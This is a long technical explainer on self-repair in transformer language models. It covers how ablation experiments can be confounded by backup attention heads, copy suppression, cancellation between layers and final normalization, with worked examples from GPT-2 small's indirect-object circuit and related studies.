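# Self-repair and backup components in transformers, and what they do to inference from ablation

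## What an ablation is meant to show and how self-repair interferes

Self-repair occurs when a trained language model loses an internal component and other components partly compensate. Researchers found it in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the parts of a neural network compute, where they routinely switch off a component to find out what it does. The model's answer often suffered less than the component's own contribution would suggest, because later components had changed what they contributed. This is a problem for the method because experimenters wanted to use the damage to the answer as a measure of the component's importance.

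Researchers have studied self-repair in transformers, the kind of network behind almost every current language model. The argument about it depends on how a transformer adds up the outputs of its components to produce an answer.

### How a transformer arrives at an answer

A transformer language model predicts what comes next in a text. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Most work on ablation relies on the description of the remaining steps in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a running sum, called the residual stream, which starts as that token's list of numbers. An attention layer adds to this sum. The layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each of which moves information from one token's position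 to another's. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which is a small network of artificial neurons, then processes each position separately. The model repeats this pair of layers dozens of times.

Every attention head and MLP layer reads the current sum in the residual stream and adds its own output to it. Because components only add, information stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it by adding its negative.

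After the last layer the model divides the sum by a measure of its overall size, a step called final normalization, and converts the result into one score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the model turns them into probabilities. One trip from tokens to logits is a forward pass. Leaving aside some constants, the arithmetic at a given position is short:

stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

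logits = (final stream ÷ normalization factor) × fixed output weights

As long as the normalization factor stays the same, a token's logit is the sum of one term from each component that wrote to the residual stream at that position. An experimenter can therefore measure how much each component contributed.

This design is still in use. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a larger model with 36 layers, 64 attention heads per layer, and a residual stream 2,880 numbers wide. Some newer models depart from the single running sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a widened residual stream, and for *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a model with four parallel streams. Those streams mix at every layer, so they don't divide the model into separate parts.

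### Taking a component out

To ablate a component, the experimenter runs the trained model but replaces that component's output with something else. Later layers then compute on the altered residual stream. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a set of texts, and resample ablation with its output on a different text.

None of these methods removes a component cleanly. Zero is an arbitrary value, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, because nothing in training makes it neutral. If a head always adds roughly the same constant and later layers have come to depend on it, zeroing the head does damage that has little to do with the current text. Mean and resample ablation avoid much of this problem, but they delete only what varies across the reference texts and leave in place whatever those texts share. *Transformer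 Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) counts this as an advantage because it lets an experimenter isolate one narrow task. It also means that the substituted output is rarely empty of information. If every reference text ends just before a person's name, for example, the output may still carry the information that a name comes next.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of harm that an ablation can do. Deletion removes the information the component held about the text. Spoofing occurs when the substitute carries information that is wrong for the text or clashes with what the other components hold. To see how much of the harm is spoofing, they searched for the constant substitute that hurts the model least. They tested GPT-2 small (OpenAI, 2019) on completing sentences with the name of the person who receives something. For the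 median component, the best constant did 11% as much harm as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation.

Ablation can thus overstate a component's importance because of spoofing or understate it because of self-repair, and a single before-and-after comparison gives only the net result. Replacing the component with the best constant does not prevent self-repair, because Li and Janson also let later components respond while they measure the harm. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) treat zero, mean and resample ablation as uncontrolled doses of the same intervention.

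### Direct, indirect and total effects

A component can contribute to a correct answer by adding to the correct token's score directly or by producing output that later components use. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, used definitions from causal inference to distinguish these two contributions.

The total effect is the change in the answer's score when the experimenter ablates the component and lets everything after it respond. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter changes the component's output but holds every other component at its value from the intact run, so that only the component's own term in the sum changes. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter keeps the component's normal output but gives the later components the values they would have had after the ablation.

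Since the logit is a sum, we can estimate a component's direct effect without running an ablation. We multiply the component's output by the output weights for the token in question, using the normalization factor from the intact run. A head with a direct effect of 0.5 logits on the correct token raises that token's odds against all the others by a factor of about 1.65.

Only components that write at the final token position can have a direct effect on the prediction made there. A head that carries a fact from the third word of a text to the seventh has a direct effect of zero, however much the prediction depends on that head. Most measurements of self-repair concern direct effects, so they show how well a model replaces a lost direct contribution to the answer. They reveal much less about how well it replaces lost information that was being moved between positions.

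McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect of ablating a component to be at least as large as its direct effect, because ablation removes the component's own contribution to the output and may also break later components that relied on it. In the model they studied, the total effect was mostly smaller, in part because of what they named the Hydra effect, in which a later attention layer contributes more after an earlier one is ablated.

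### The self-repair formula

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned this gap into a number:

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the component's direct effect)

Their example is a head that adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. The experimenter replaces its output with one from an unrelated text, which adds roughly nothing to that logit, so the head's direct effect changes by −0.5. If the rest of the model did not respond, the logit would also drop by 0.5, but it drops by only 0.2. Self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, meaning the rest of the model made up three fifths of the loss.

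In the previous section's terms, the formula is total effect minus direct effect. It captures everything the rest of the network did differently, and it can be positive or negative. If the logit in the example had dropped by 0.8, the result would have been −0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage rather than repair, since the later components performed worse without the head. If the logit had risen by 0.1, self-repair would have been 0.6, more than the head had contributed. Rushing and Nanda saw such overshoots on some individual tokens.

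The figure is a net one, so 0.3 could also be 0.7 of repair in some places minus 0.4 of breakage in others. It doesn't identify the components responsible or imply that the model has a mechanism specifically for repair. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that it had one, but then traced part of the effect to the final normalization, which runs on every forward pass whether or not anything has been ablated.

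Rushing and Nanda use "logit difference" for the change in one token's logit between the intact and the ablated run. In much of the other literature, the term means the right answer's logit minus that of a named wrong answer within a single run, also called the margin. Only the margin shows whether the model still prefers the right answer to the wrong one.

### Lesion inference and two ways it goes wrong

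The reasoning behind ablation is much older than neural networks. Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018), in *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, illustrate it with the patient H.M., who had a severe inability to form new memories after surgeons removed part of his temporal lobes, mainly the hippocampus. Researchers concluded that the hippocampus plays a crucial part in acquiring memories. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, call this kind of reasoning lesion inference. Researchers infer what a part does, or what it connects, from what changes when it is removed.

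If a function fails after a part is removed, experimenters infer that the part contributed to it. The inference from a surviving function to a part that did not matter is much weaker. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* (Seghier and Price, 2023) lists several reasons why it fails in brains. One is that different sets of regions can sustain the same ability, so the same damage disables one patient and spares another. The paper also cites an older conclusion by Grobstein, that lesions can show that a circuit is adequate for a behaviour but not that it is necessary. When a function survives, then, the lesion shows that the remaining parts are enough to perform it, but not whether the missing part was performing it before.

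Self-repair brings the same weakness into transformers, where it invites two errors.

Self-repair can lead an experimenter to judge an important component unimportant. The head in the example has a direct effect of 0.5, but ablating it causes a measured damage of only 0.2. A head that contributes 0.25 and gets no repair would therefore rank above it. Rushing and Nanda call ablation "an unreliable tool" for this reason. They also ask whether a head with a large direct effect was irrelevant, or important and compensated for, if the model fully repairs its loss. The total effect alone cannot answer that question.

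Much ablation work aims to find a circuit, the small set of components that together produce some behaviour. Self-repair is often tolerable here because the task only requires separating components that matter from those that don't. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large fractional error in their measured effects doesn't hide them. Self-repair is a greater problem for borderline components and when the repair is complete. It also interferes with the check that usually follows, since removing the main components can activate dormant ones that the circuit left out, as Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Conditional Co-Ablation*.

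The other error is to conclude that a connection is unimportant because cutting it didn't change the answer. Experimenters can ablate a connection as well as a component, by changing what one component passes to one particular later component and leaving everything else alone. The answer can stay the same even when the connection carried important information, because that information may also travel by other paths. All components at a position read from the same running sum, so any layer can in principle pick up what any earlier layer wrote, and attention heads can carry the same fact between positions more than once.

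Testing every path is infeasible in a large model. Zavaglia and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, correctly working out what each brain region contributes requires data on every combination of intact and damaged regions. Their stroke data cover eight regions per hemisphere, which makes 256 combinations. The larger gpt-oss model has 2,304 attention heads, so the number of combinations has 694 digits.

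### When the reports stay normal

The worry about cut connections has a precedent in split-brain surgery. Surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain, to relieve severe epilepsy. Patients mostly talk and behave as they did before, but careful tests can show that the half that controls speech lacks visual information the other half has just received.

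Suppose an experimenter removes an apparent link between the components of a language model that hold some piece of information and the components that produce the model's reports. If the reports stay normal, the link may never have been needed, the information may have taken another route, or the model may have produced the right answer without the information.

For example, a text might mention early on that Ana's car is red and end with a question asking for its colour. The experimenter ablates the heads that seem to carry the colour to the end of the text, and the model still answers "red". Those heads may never have carried the colour. Other heads may now carry it instead, which is rerouting. Or the colour may no longer reach the end of the text, and the model answers "red" because that is a common colour for a car. In that last case the model is split with respect to this fact: one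 part holds the information, but the part that answers cannot access it. The self-repair formula does not distinguish rerouting from a split, because a later component can raise the logit for "red" by the same amount whether it has received the colour or merely favours a likely word. Other tests can distinguish them, such as changing the colour in the text and checking whether the answer changes to match.

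In transformer self-repair, the layers after an ablated component compensate for it in the same forward pass, with every weight unchanged. Restoring the component's normal output returns the model to its original answer. If information does take another route after the ablation, the weights for that route already existed. Recovery in patients can involve new connections. Seghier and Price report that reorganization and recovery can continue for years after a stroke, so a patient tested late may be using connections that did not exist, or did not serve the same function, on the day of the injury. Engineers can also retrain a damaged network until it performs well again, but this changes its weights.

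## Deleting attention heads on a single task: the backup heads of GPT-2 small

Researchers first came across self-repair while checking whether they had missed part of a circuit. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes one kind of sentence, and traced the last step to three attention heads that copy the right name into the output. When they ablated all three at once, the model still scored the right name above the wrong one, by a margin only about 5% smaller than before.

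GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each and is tiny next to current models. Researchers still use it in papers from 2026 to study self-repair on this task because earlier work established roughly what the relevant heads do.

### The task

The task is indirect object identification. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences by filling 15 templates with random first names from a list of 100, and they varied which name came first. A model that always favoured certain names, or always chose the first one, would therefore have an average margin of about zero.

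The margin is Mary's logit minus John's. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and giving the one left over. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model does something similar, using 26 of its 144 heads.

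### How the circuit arrives at "Mary"

An attention head computes a query at the current position and compares it with a key computed at each earlier position. The better a position's key matches the query, the larger the share of attention that position receives, and the more of its information the head copies to the current position. A head in an earlier layer can change where a later head attends by changing the later head's query.

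The circuit first detects that "John" has occurred twice. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first one and record its position. Induction heads get the same information less directly. Previous-token heads have already marked the word after the first "John" as following "John", and the induction heads at the second "John" attend to that marked word. Induction heads usually help a model continue repeated text by predicting that whatever followed a word last time will follow it again. In this circuit, their output points to the repeated name.

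The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) then pass this information to the end of the sentence. At the final word, "to", they put about half of their attention on the second "John", and their output changes the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to "John". This output carries both the name and its position. Wang and colleagues found that position matters more by replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. The margin fell from 3.55 to 2.45 when the replacements carried a random name but the right position, and to −0.99, meaning that the model preferred "John", when they carried the right name but the wrong position.

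The name movers attend to names from the final word and raise the score of whatever name they attend to. Because the S-inhibition heads have steered them away from "John", most of their attention (0.59 on average) goes to "Mary". Wang and colleagues checked this copying by computing from the weights what each head would write if it attended only to a single name. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) also classified all three as name-copying heads from their weights.

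Two other heads, the negative name movers, attend to names in the same way but lower the names' scores, which works against the right answer on this task. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which reduces its loss when it is wrong.

The table lists all 26 heads. Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

| Group | Heads | Where they attend | What they contribute |
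|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | from each word to the one before it | mark the word that follows the first "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | from the second "John" to the first | signal the repetition and its position |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | from the second "John" to the word after the first | signal the repetition and its position |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | from "to" to the second "John" | steer the name movers away from "John" |
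| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | from "to" to "Mary" | raise the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | from "to" to "Mary" | lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | varies from head to head | selected for their effect after the name movers are gone |

If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, also repeating the other name should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, and the model then preferred "John" 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about John did not have this effect.

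### The knockout

Wang and colleagues had found the name movers by path patching. They replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, and kept every other head's output at its original value, so the change could reach the logits only through the residual stream and the MLP layers. This approximately measures a head's direct effect. Heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 had the largest positive effects.

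Each group in the circuit contains several heads that do much the same thing, so the search might have missed some name movers. To check, Wang and colleagues ablated all three known name movers at once. They used mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names, so that the replacement did not indicate which name to give.

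They expected the model to fail, but its margin of 3.56 logits fell by 5%, or about 0.18, which lowers the odds on "Mary" from about 35 to 1 to about 29 to 1. Gong and colleagues repeated the knockout in 2026 and measured a somewhat larger drop, of 0.28 from a margin of 2.57.

Wang and colleagues then ran path patching again on the damaged model. Heads that had previously contributed a little to the right answer were now its main contributors. Both negative name movers now pushed against "Mary" less, and 10.7 even pushed towards the right answer. Wang and colleagues picked the eight heads whose positive effect exceeded a threshold of 2% and that did not already belong to another group, and called them backup name movers. They describe this choice as arbitrary. Some S-inhibition heads also contributed directly after the knockout.

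The eight heads have little in common beyond this. In the intact model, 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and "John" and copy both, which adds little to the margin. Head 11.2 mostly attends to the first "John" and copies it. Head 9.7 attends to the second "John". The paper's main text describes it as copying that name, but the appendix describes it as writing negatively.

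A further difficulty is that two of these heads, 9.0 and 9.7, produce exactly the same output with and without the knockout. They share a layer with two of the name movers and come before the third, and heads in the same layer all read the residual stream before any of them writes to it. If the measured effect of 9.0 or 9.7 on the answer changed, the cause must come later in the network, in the MLP layers or the final normalization. Only the other six heads can respond to the loss of a name mover by attending to something different.

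Wang and colleagues wrote that it was unclear why the compensation happened or how it worked. They suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but did not test this.

### Copy suppression

Work on the negative name movers offered an explanation for part of the effect. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of these heads, 10.7, on ordinary web text and found that its main function is what they call copy suppression. When earlier components already predict a token that occurs in the text, the head attends back to that token and lowers its score.

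For example, given the phrase "All's fair in love and", early components predict "love" again, because words that have already appeared tend to recur. Head 10.7 matches that prediction with the earlier "love", attends to that word and lowers the score of "love" as the next word, which leaves more probability for "war". Such cases made up 80% of a sample of the predictions that the head improved most.

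McDougall and colleagues also tested the two halves of the mechanism on the weights. To test attention, they gave the head a query consisting only of the prediction of a single token. For about 96% of the vocabulary, the predicted token was the best match for the query. To test suppression, they computed what the head writes when it attends to a single token. In about 85% of cases, that token was among the ten whose scores fell the most. They then removed everything the head does except these two things, which preserved an average of 77% of its effect on the model's predictions.

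A head that makes the right answer less likely on one task can thus be useful overall. McDougall and colleagues found that removing the direct effect of head 10.7 turned GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, which fits the guess about hedging. They caution that this influence on confidence may be a side effect and not the reason the head formed.

Copy suppression produces self-repair without any component replacing the deleted heads' contribution. On the Mary and John sentence, the name movers write "Mary" into the residual stream, and head 10.7 responds by attending to "Mary" and lowering its score. Without the name movers, that prediction is much weaker, so head 10.7 attends less to "Mary" and suppresses it less. Suppose the name movers add 2 logits to the margin and the negative heads subtract 1.5 in response. Deleting the name movers removes both effects,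 so the margin drops by only 0.5. This kind of self-repair is release, in which a component opposes the signal less, as distinct from recruitment, in which another component supplies more of it.

McDougall and colleagues checked that the name movers control the negative heads by replacing what the negative heads received from them with the equivalent from sentences about unrelated people. This almost eliminated the difference between the negative heads' attention to "Mary" and to "John", which fell to 0.08 for head 10.7 and to 0.0006 for head 11.10.

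To find out how much of the repair this explains, they measured what every later head added to the margin before and after ablating the name movers:

a head's share of self-repair = (its contribution after − its contribution before) ÷ (the sum of these changes over all later components)

The two negative heads together accounted for 39%. Like the result of the self-repair formula, this percentage is a share of a net figure, so the remaining 61% may have more than one cause.

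Release can bring a negative head's contribution up to zero, but Wang and colleagues saw head 10.7's contribution go above zero. This is possible because a head that lowers John's score more than Mary's increases the margin. In GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model, one negative head works this way even when nothing is ablated. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found that it attends only to the second "John" and lowers that name's score. They also found that it mattered more to the margin than any other single head. "Negative" describes what a head writes, and whether that helps or hurts depends on where the head attends.

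The negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also compensate for each other. Both suppress predicted tokens, and 11.10 is one layer later. If 10.7 is ablated, the token it would have suppressed is still strongly predicted when 11.10 reads the residual stream, so 11.10 suppresses it more. An experimenter who ablates only 10.7 will therefore tend to underestimate its effect.

### What the backup heads respond to

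McDougall and colleagues found that when the name movers predict "Mary", negative heads attend more to "Mary" and backup heads attend less. A backup head raises the score of the name it attends to, so when the name movers are deleted, it attends more to "Mary" and raises that name's score. McDougall and colleagues also found signs of both patterns in the weights by calculating how a name mover's output would change the attention of each later head across 141 names.

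They could not identify which part of the name movers' output the backup heads respond to. The obvious candidate was the prediction of "Mary", which copy suppression depends on. To test this, they ablated the name movers and passed the resulting change to the later heads' queries, without the part that predicts "Mary". Most backup heads still responded about as strongly as before, so the signal that normally holds them back must lie mainly in another part of the name movers' output. Even for the negative heads, the prediction of "Mary" was only part of what guides attention.

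Rushing and Nanda suggested that name movers and backup heads respond to the same signal, which earlier layers leave in the residual stream when a name needs copying. In their account, the name movers mostly remove this signal or mark the copying as done when they respond to it. If the name movers are ablated, the signal remains and the backup heads act on it. As evidence, Rushing and Nanda replaced the backup heads' usual input with the residual stream that the name movers read, and the backup heads began copying names.

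That experiment bypasses every attention head and MLP layer between the two points. It shows that something in between normally keeps the backup heads from copying, but not that the name movers are responsible. It also explains nothing about 9.0 and 9.7, which already read the same stream as 9.6 and 9.9. Ahmad and colleagues have since challenged the idea that backup heads switch on at all. They argue that most of the heads that could respond in this circuit were opposing the signal before any ablation.

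### "Backup" as a role

Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads sometimes move names on more general text even when nothing is ablated, contrary to the original belief that they stay idle until other heads are ablated. Wang and colleagues had already seen a hint of this activity when they gave the model sequences of random tokens that repeated halfway through, so that it could predict the second half by copying from the first. Most of the name movers and backup heads helped to predict the next token, and the negative heads worked against it.

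Merullo and colleagues found the same groups of heads in GPT-2 medium, then studied a different task, in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and has to give the colour of one of them. Of the 32 heads that mattered most across the two tasks, 25 (78%) were shared. Several heads that copied names on the first task copied colours on the second. The S-inhibition heads were also active on the second task, but their signal was spread over all the colours and slightly hurt performance.

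These heads therefore seem to be general copying heads. Whether one of them counts as a name mover or a backup depends on the text and on which other heads are working. So a head's status as a backup on the Mary and John sentences is weak evidence of how important it is on other tasks, where it may have the main role.

### What one knockout can establish

After the knockout, GPT-2 small kept about 95% of its margin. Names and word order varied at random, so without information about which name was repeated, the model's average margin would have been near zero. The answer must therefore have reached the output through components other than the three name movers. Release alone cannot explain this, because a head that stops opposing "Mary" adds nothing in favour of that name. In the terms used earlier, the model was not split with respect to the name.

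However, the rerouting covers only the last step. The S-inhibition heads sit in layers 7 and 8, before all the name movers, so the knockout did not affect how the model detects the repeated name and sends that information to the end of the sentence. It therefore doesn't show that the model could replace those earlier heads. Rushing and Nanda informally observed that the model does not seem to repair the loss of previous-token and induction heads.

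The name movers had the largest positive direct effects of any heads in the intact model, so the small drop also doesn't show that they were unimportant there. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in the MLP layers. Knocking out all eleven layers after the first reduced the margin to −1.1, so the model scored the wrong name above the correct one. Knocking out any one of the eleven did little harm, so testing them only one at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered much.

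The discovery also weakened the usual test of a circuit's correctness, in which researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether it can still do the task. The 26-head circuit passed, with 87% of the full model's margin. A simpler circuit with only 13 of those heads, which left out the backup and negative heads and some of the induction and duplicate-token heads, came closer, within 0.1 logits of the full model. Wang and colleagues therefore added a harder test, called completeness, which ablates the same heads in the circuit and in the whole model and checks whether both are affected equally. The simpler circuit clearly failed because it lacked the backup heads that compensated for the ablations in the whole model.

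The full circuit closely matched the model when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or entire groups from both. But when they searched step by step for the sets whose removal made the two differ most, they found some that produced a difference of as much as 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original margin. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and they could not interpret them. Evidently, components beyond the circuit and its eight backup heads contribute to the task when some combinations of heads are removed.

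The 5% is an average over many sentences, so it could reflect a small loss on every sentence or large losses on some and gains on others. *ObserverBench* (2026) tested this by removing sets of four to ten heads from the same three late groups. The task was to choose a set that would lower the margin by a given amount on each sentence. Even when every set's average effect was known exactly, choosing by that average found the best set in only 3 of 30 cases, because sets with the right average often lowered the margin far too much on some sentences and far too little on others.

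## Deleting layers and heads across factual prompts and ordinary text

Knocking out GPT-2 small's name movers didn't show whether self-repair also occurs in other models or on other kinds of sentences. Two studies tested this with a method that doesn't require knowing what any component does. The experimenter ablates one unit and measures how much each later component's contribution to the answer changes. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers of a larger model on factual prompts. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads in several models on ordinary text. The terms "Hydra effect" and "anti-erasure" come from these two papers, though later experiments have revised parts of their explanations.

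### Whole layers on factual prompts

McGrath and colleagues used a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Their 1,209 prompts came from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements, and each ended just before the answer, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They tracked the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first, which was "baseball" for this prompt.

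They measured the direct and total effects of every attention layer and every MLP layer at the last token position. To measure the total effect, they used resample ablation, which replaces a layer's output with its output on another prompt from the collection. A single replacement can itself make the answer more or less likely, so they used 15 per prompt.

The direct effect was larger than the total effect for most layers and prompts. The researchers had expected the total effect to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also harm later layers that rely on it. The two effects correlated poorly except in late layers, which makes sense because few components remain that could respond.

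McGrath and colleagues then compared each later layer's contribution before and after an ablation. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more to the top token, while the other attention layers barely changed. Many later MLP layers lowered the top token's score in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

They named the attention response after the Hydra, the monster of Greek myth that grew new heads to replace severed ones. They concede the comparison is loose, because sometimes only one head grows in importance, and the replacement usually makes up for only part of the original's effect. DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, so self-repair does not require dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected as a cause in GPT-2 small.

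### How much of the loss comes back

McGrath and colleagues measured compensation by adding up the changes in what all later layers contributed after removing a layer, for every layer on every prompt. For each attention layer, they then fitted a straight line relating its direct effect on a prompt to the compensation that followed its removal. The slope gives the share of the lost contribution that later layers restore, and the variance explained shows how closely individual prompts follow the line.

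The fit was tightest at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. That figure measures how closely the points follow the line, not how much of the loss the model recovered. If later layers always restored half of what was missing, the line would explain 100% of the variance and half the loss would remain. The slope was below one for every layer past layer 13, so restoration was incomplete. At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, the model made up about 70% of the loss. Removing a layer that adds 2 logits would then lower the output by only about 0.6 logits.

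Early layers showed no such relationship. Ablating them did a lot of damage, but they had almost no direct effect, so almost nothing could count as restored by this measure.

The source of the compensation also changed with depth. After ablations of earlier layers, much of the response came from attention layers. By layer 22 the MLP layers' response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers that cancelled less. McGrath and colleagues credit the 92% figure to the Hydra effect, but very little of the response at that layer came from attention layers contributing more.

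### The toy model

A total effect near zero has more than one possible explanation. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a model that fits on one line:

y = x + f(x, u)

Here u is the input and x is a component that copies it, so x = u in the intact model. The function f is the rest of the network after x, which can depend on both x and u, and y is the output. To ablate the component, we set x to 0. The total effect is zero if y stays the same, and two quite different functions f leave y unchanged.

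One is erasure, where f = −x. In the intact model, f cancels u, so y = u − u = 0. After the ablation, f has nothing to cancel, so y = 0 + 0 = 0.

The other is a backup, with f = 0 when x = u and f = u otherwise. In the intact model, y = u + 0 = u. After the ablation, y = 0 + u = u. McGrath and colleagues call this case self-repair, but here that term also covers release, so the table, which shows y for u = 2, calls it recruitment.

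| | Intact | x set to 0, f free to respond | x set to 0, f held at its intact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Recruitment | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

In both rows the ablation has a total effect of 0 and a direct effect of −2, so the self-repair formula gives 0 − (−2) = 2. But under erasure the output didn't depend on the input even before the ablation, so the ablation removed nothing the answer relied on. Under recruitment the output depends on the input both before and after the ablation, which is possible only because f has its own access to u.

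The change in f does not distinguish erasure from recruitment either, because f rises by 2 in both cases. The experimenter also has to check f's contribution in the intact model, which was −2 under erasure and 0 under recruitment.

The backup function in this example contains a switch, but f = u − x, which has no switch and shrinks as x grows, produces the same values in the table. Ahmad and colleagues make the general point that a single deletion cannot show whether a component switches on or always responds in proportion to its input.

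### Erasure in undamaged models

In some models, components routinely erase some of what earlier components wrote to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues speculated in 2021 that some components do this to free up space. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a small four-layer model. The output of one first-layer head stays almost intact in the stream until the third layer, where six of the eight heads write in the opposite direction and together remove about 91% of it.

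To check that these six heads were reacting to the earlier head, Janiak and colleagues subtracted the earlier head's output from the information the six heads copy. With that change, 91% of the earlier head's output remained in the residual stream after the third layer's attention step, compared with 12% normally.

Erasure can make a direct effect misleading. Given "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and the early head's direct effect appears to favour "bottom" over "top". But when Janiak and colleagues fed that head unrelated text, it favoured "bottom" just as much. Its output happens to line up with the output weights for that word whatever the input, and later heads cancel most of it. In such a case, the small total effect reflects the head's contribution to the answer more accurately than the large direct effect.

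More recent work suggests that cancellation is widespread in larger models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the outputs of adjacent layers on about 100,000 tokens of text using cosine similarity, which is 1 for outputs that point the same way, 0 for unrelated outputs and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the average for adjacent layers was about −0.2. If both outputs were equally large, each layer would be cancelling a fifth of the previous layer's output. The MLP layers did most of the cancelling.

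Patrawala and colleagues found that the cancellation is selective. Of the strongest parts of a layer's output, the next layer reversed some almost completely and reinforced others. The cancellation also depends on the earlier layer's output. It grew stronger when they doubled that output in the next layer's input. When they removed the output, the cancellation weakened, and often the next layer instead supplied some of what was missing. They caution that such extreme changes put a model into states it would not otherwise enter, and that this compensation may have a separate cause.

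They found no such pattern between adjacent layers in GPT-2, where self-repair is well documented, so this kind of correction cannot explain self-repair in general. Their measure also covers everything a layer writes, most of which may not affect the score of any particular answer.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda thought McGrath and colleagues might have found such a poor match between direct and total effects because ablating a whole layer is so drastic. They therefore ablated one head at a time. They ran GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Pythia, a family of open research models, on a million tokens from the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia. They used smaller samples for other models such as Llama-7B. At each position they resample-ablated a head and measured the logit of the token that actually came next.

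A single head contributes noticeably to the right answer on only a few tokens, so an average over the whole million would consist mostly of cases in which the head contributed little. Rushing and Nanda therefore ranked the tokens separately for each head by its direct effect and kept the top 2%, or about 20,000 per million. On these tokens, many heads in the later layers of all the models showed self-repair. The results may not hold for the other 98% of a head's tokens, where it contributes less.

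Compensation was again incomplete on average, but it varied widely. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads showed self-repair on average, but the amount differed enormously from one token to the next. For the other two, the direct effect was almost useless for predicting how far the logit would move. One of these, head 20.14, often had a large direct effect, which suggests that the model sometimes compensated for nearly all of the loss of the head.

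On some tokens the repair exceeded the head's entire contribution, and on others there was hardly any. Rushing and Nanda conclude that no simple rule, such as 70% repair for all late heads, can fit the data. The 70% that McGrath and colleagues reported is therefore best read as an average for the middle layers of one model on one kind of prompt. An experimenter who ablates a head on a handful of sentences could easily see complete repair, no repair or an improvement, and learn little about what the head usually does.

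### Rescaling through the final normalization

Heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed self-repair, which is hard to explain as a response by other components. Pythia models run the attention and MLP layers at each level in parallel on the same input, so no attention head or MLP layer comes after these heads, and only the final normalization can respond when one is deleted.

Rushing and Nanda worked out what this step does. Let S be the normalization factor in the intact run and S′ the factor after the ablation. Let ΔDE be the change in the head's direct effect, calculated with the original factor S. Without any change in normalization, the new logit would be logit + ΔDE. But the model now divides by S′ instead of S, which multiplies the result by S/S′:

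new logit = (S/S′) × (logit + ΔDE)

Subtracting the original logit gives the change:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Self-repair is this change minus ΔDE, which simplifies to:

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1) × (logit + ΔDE)

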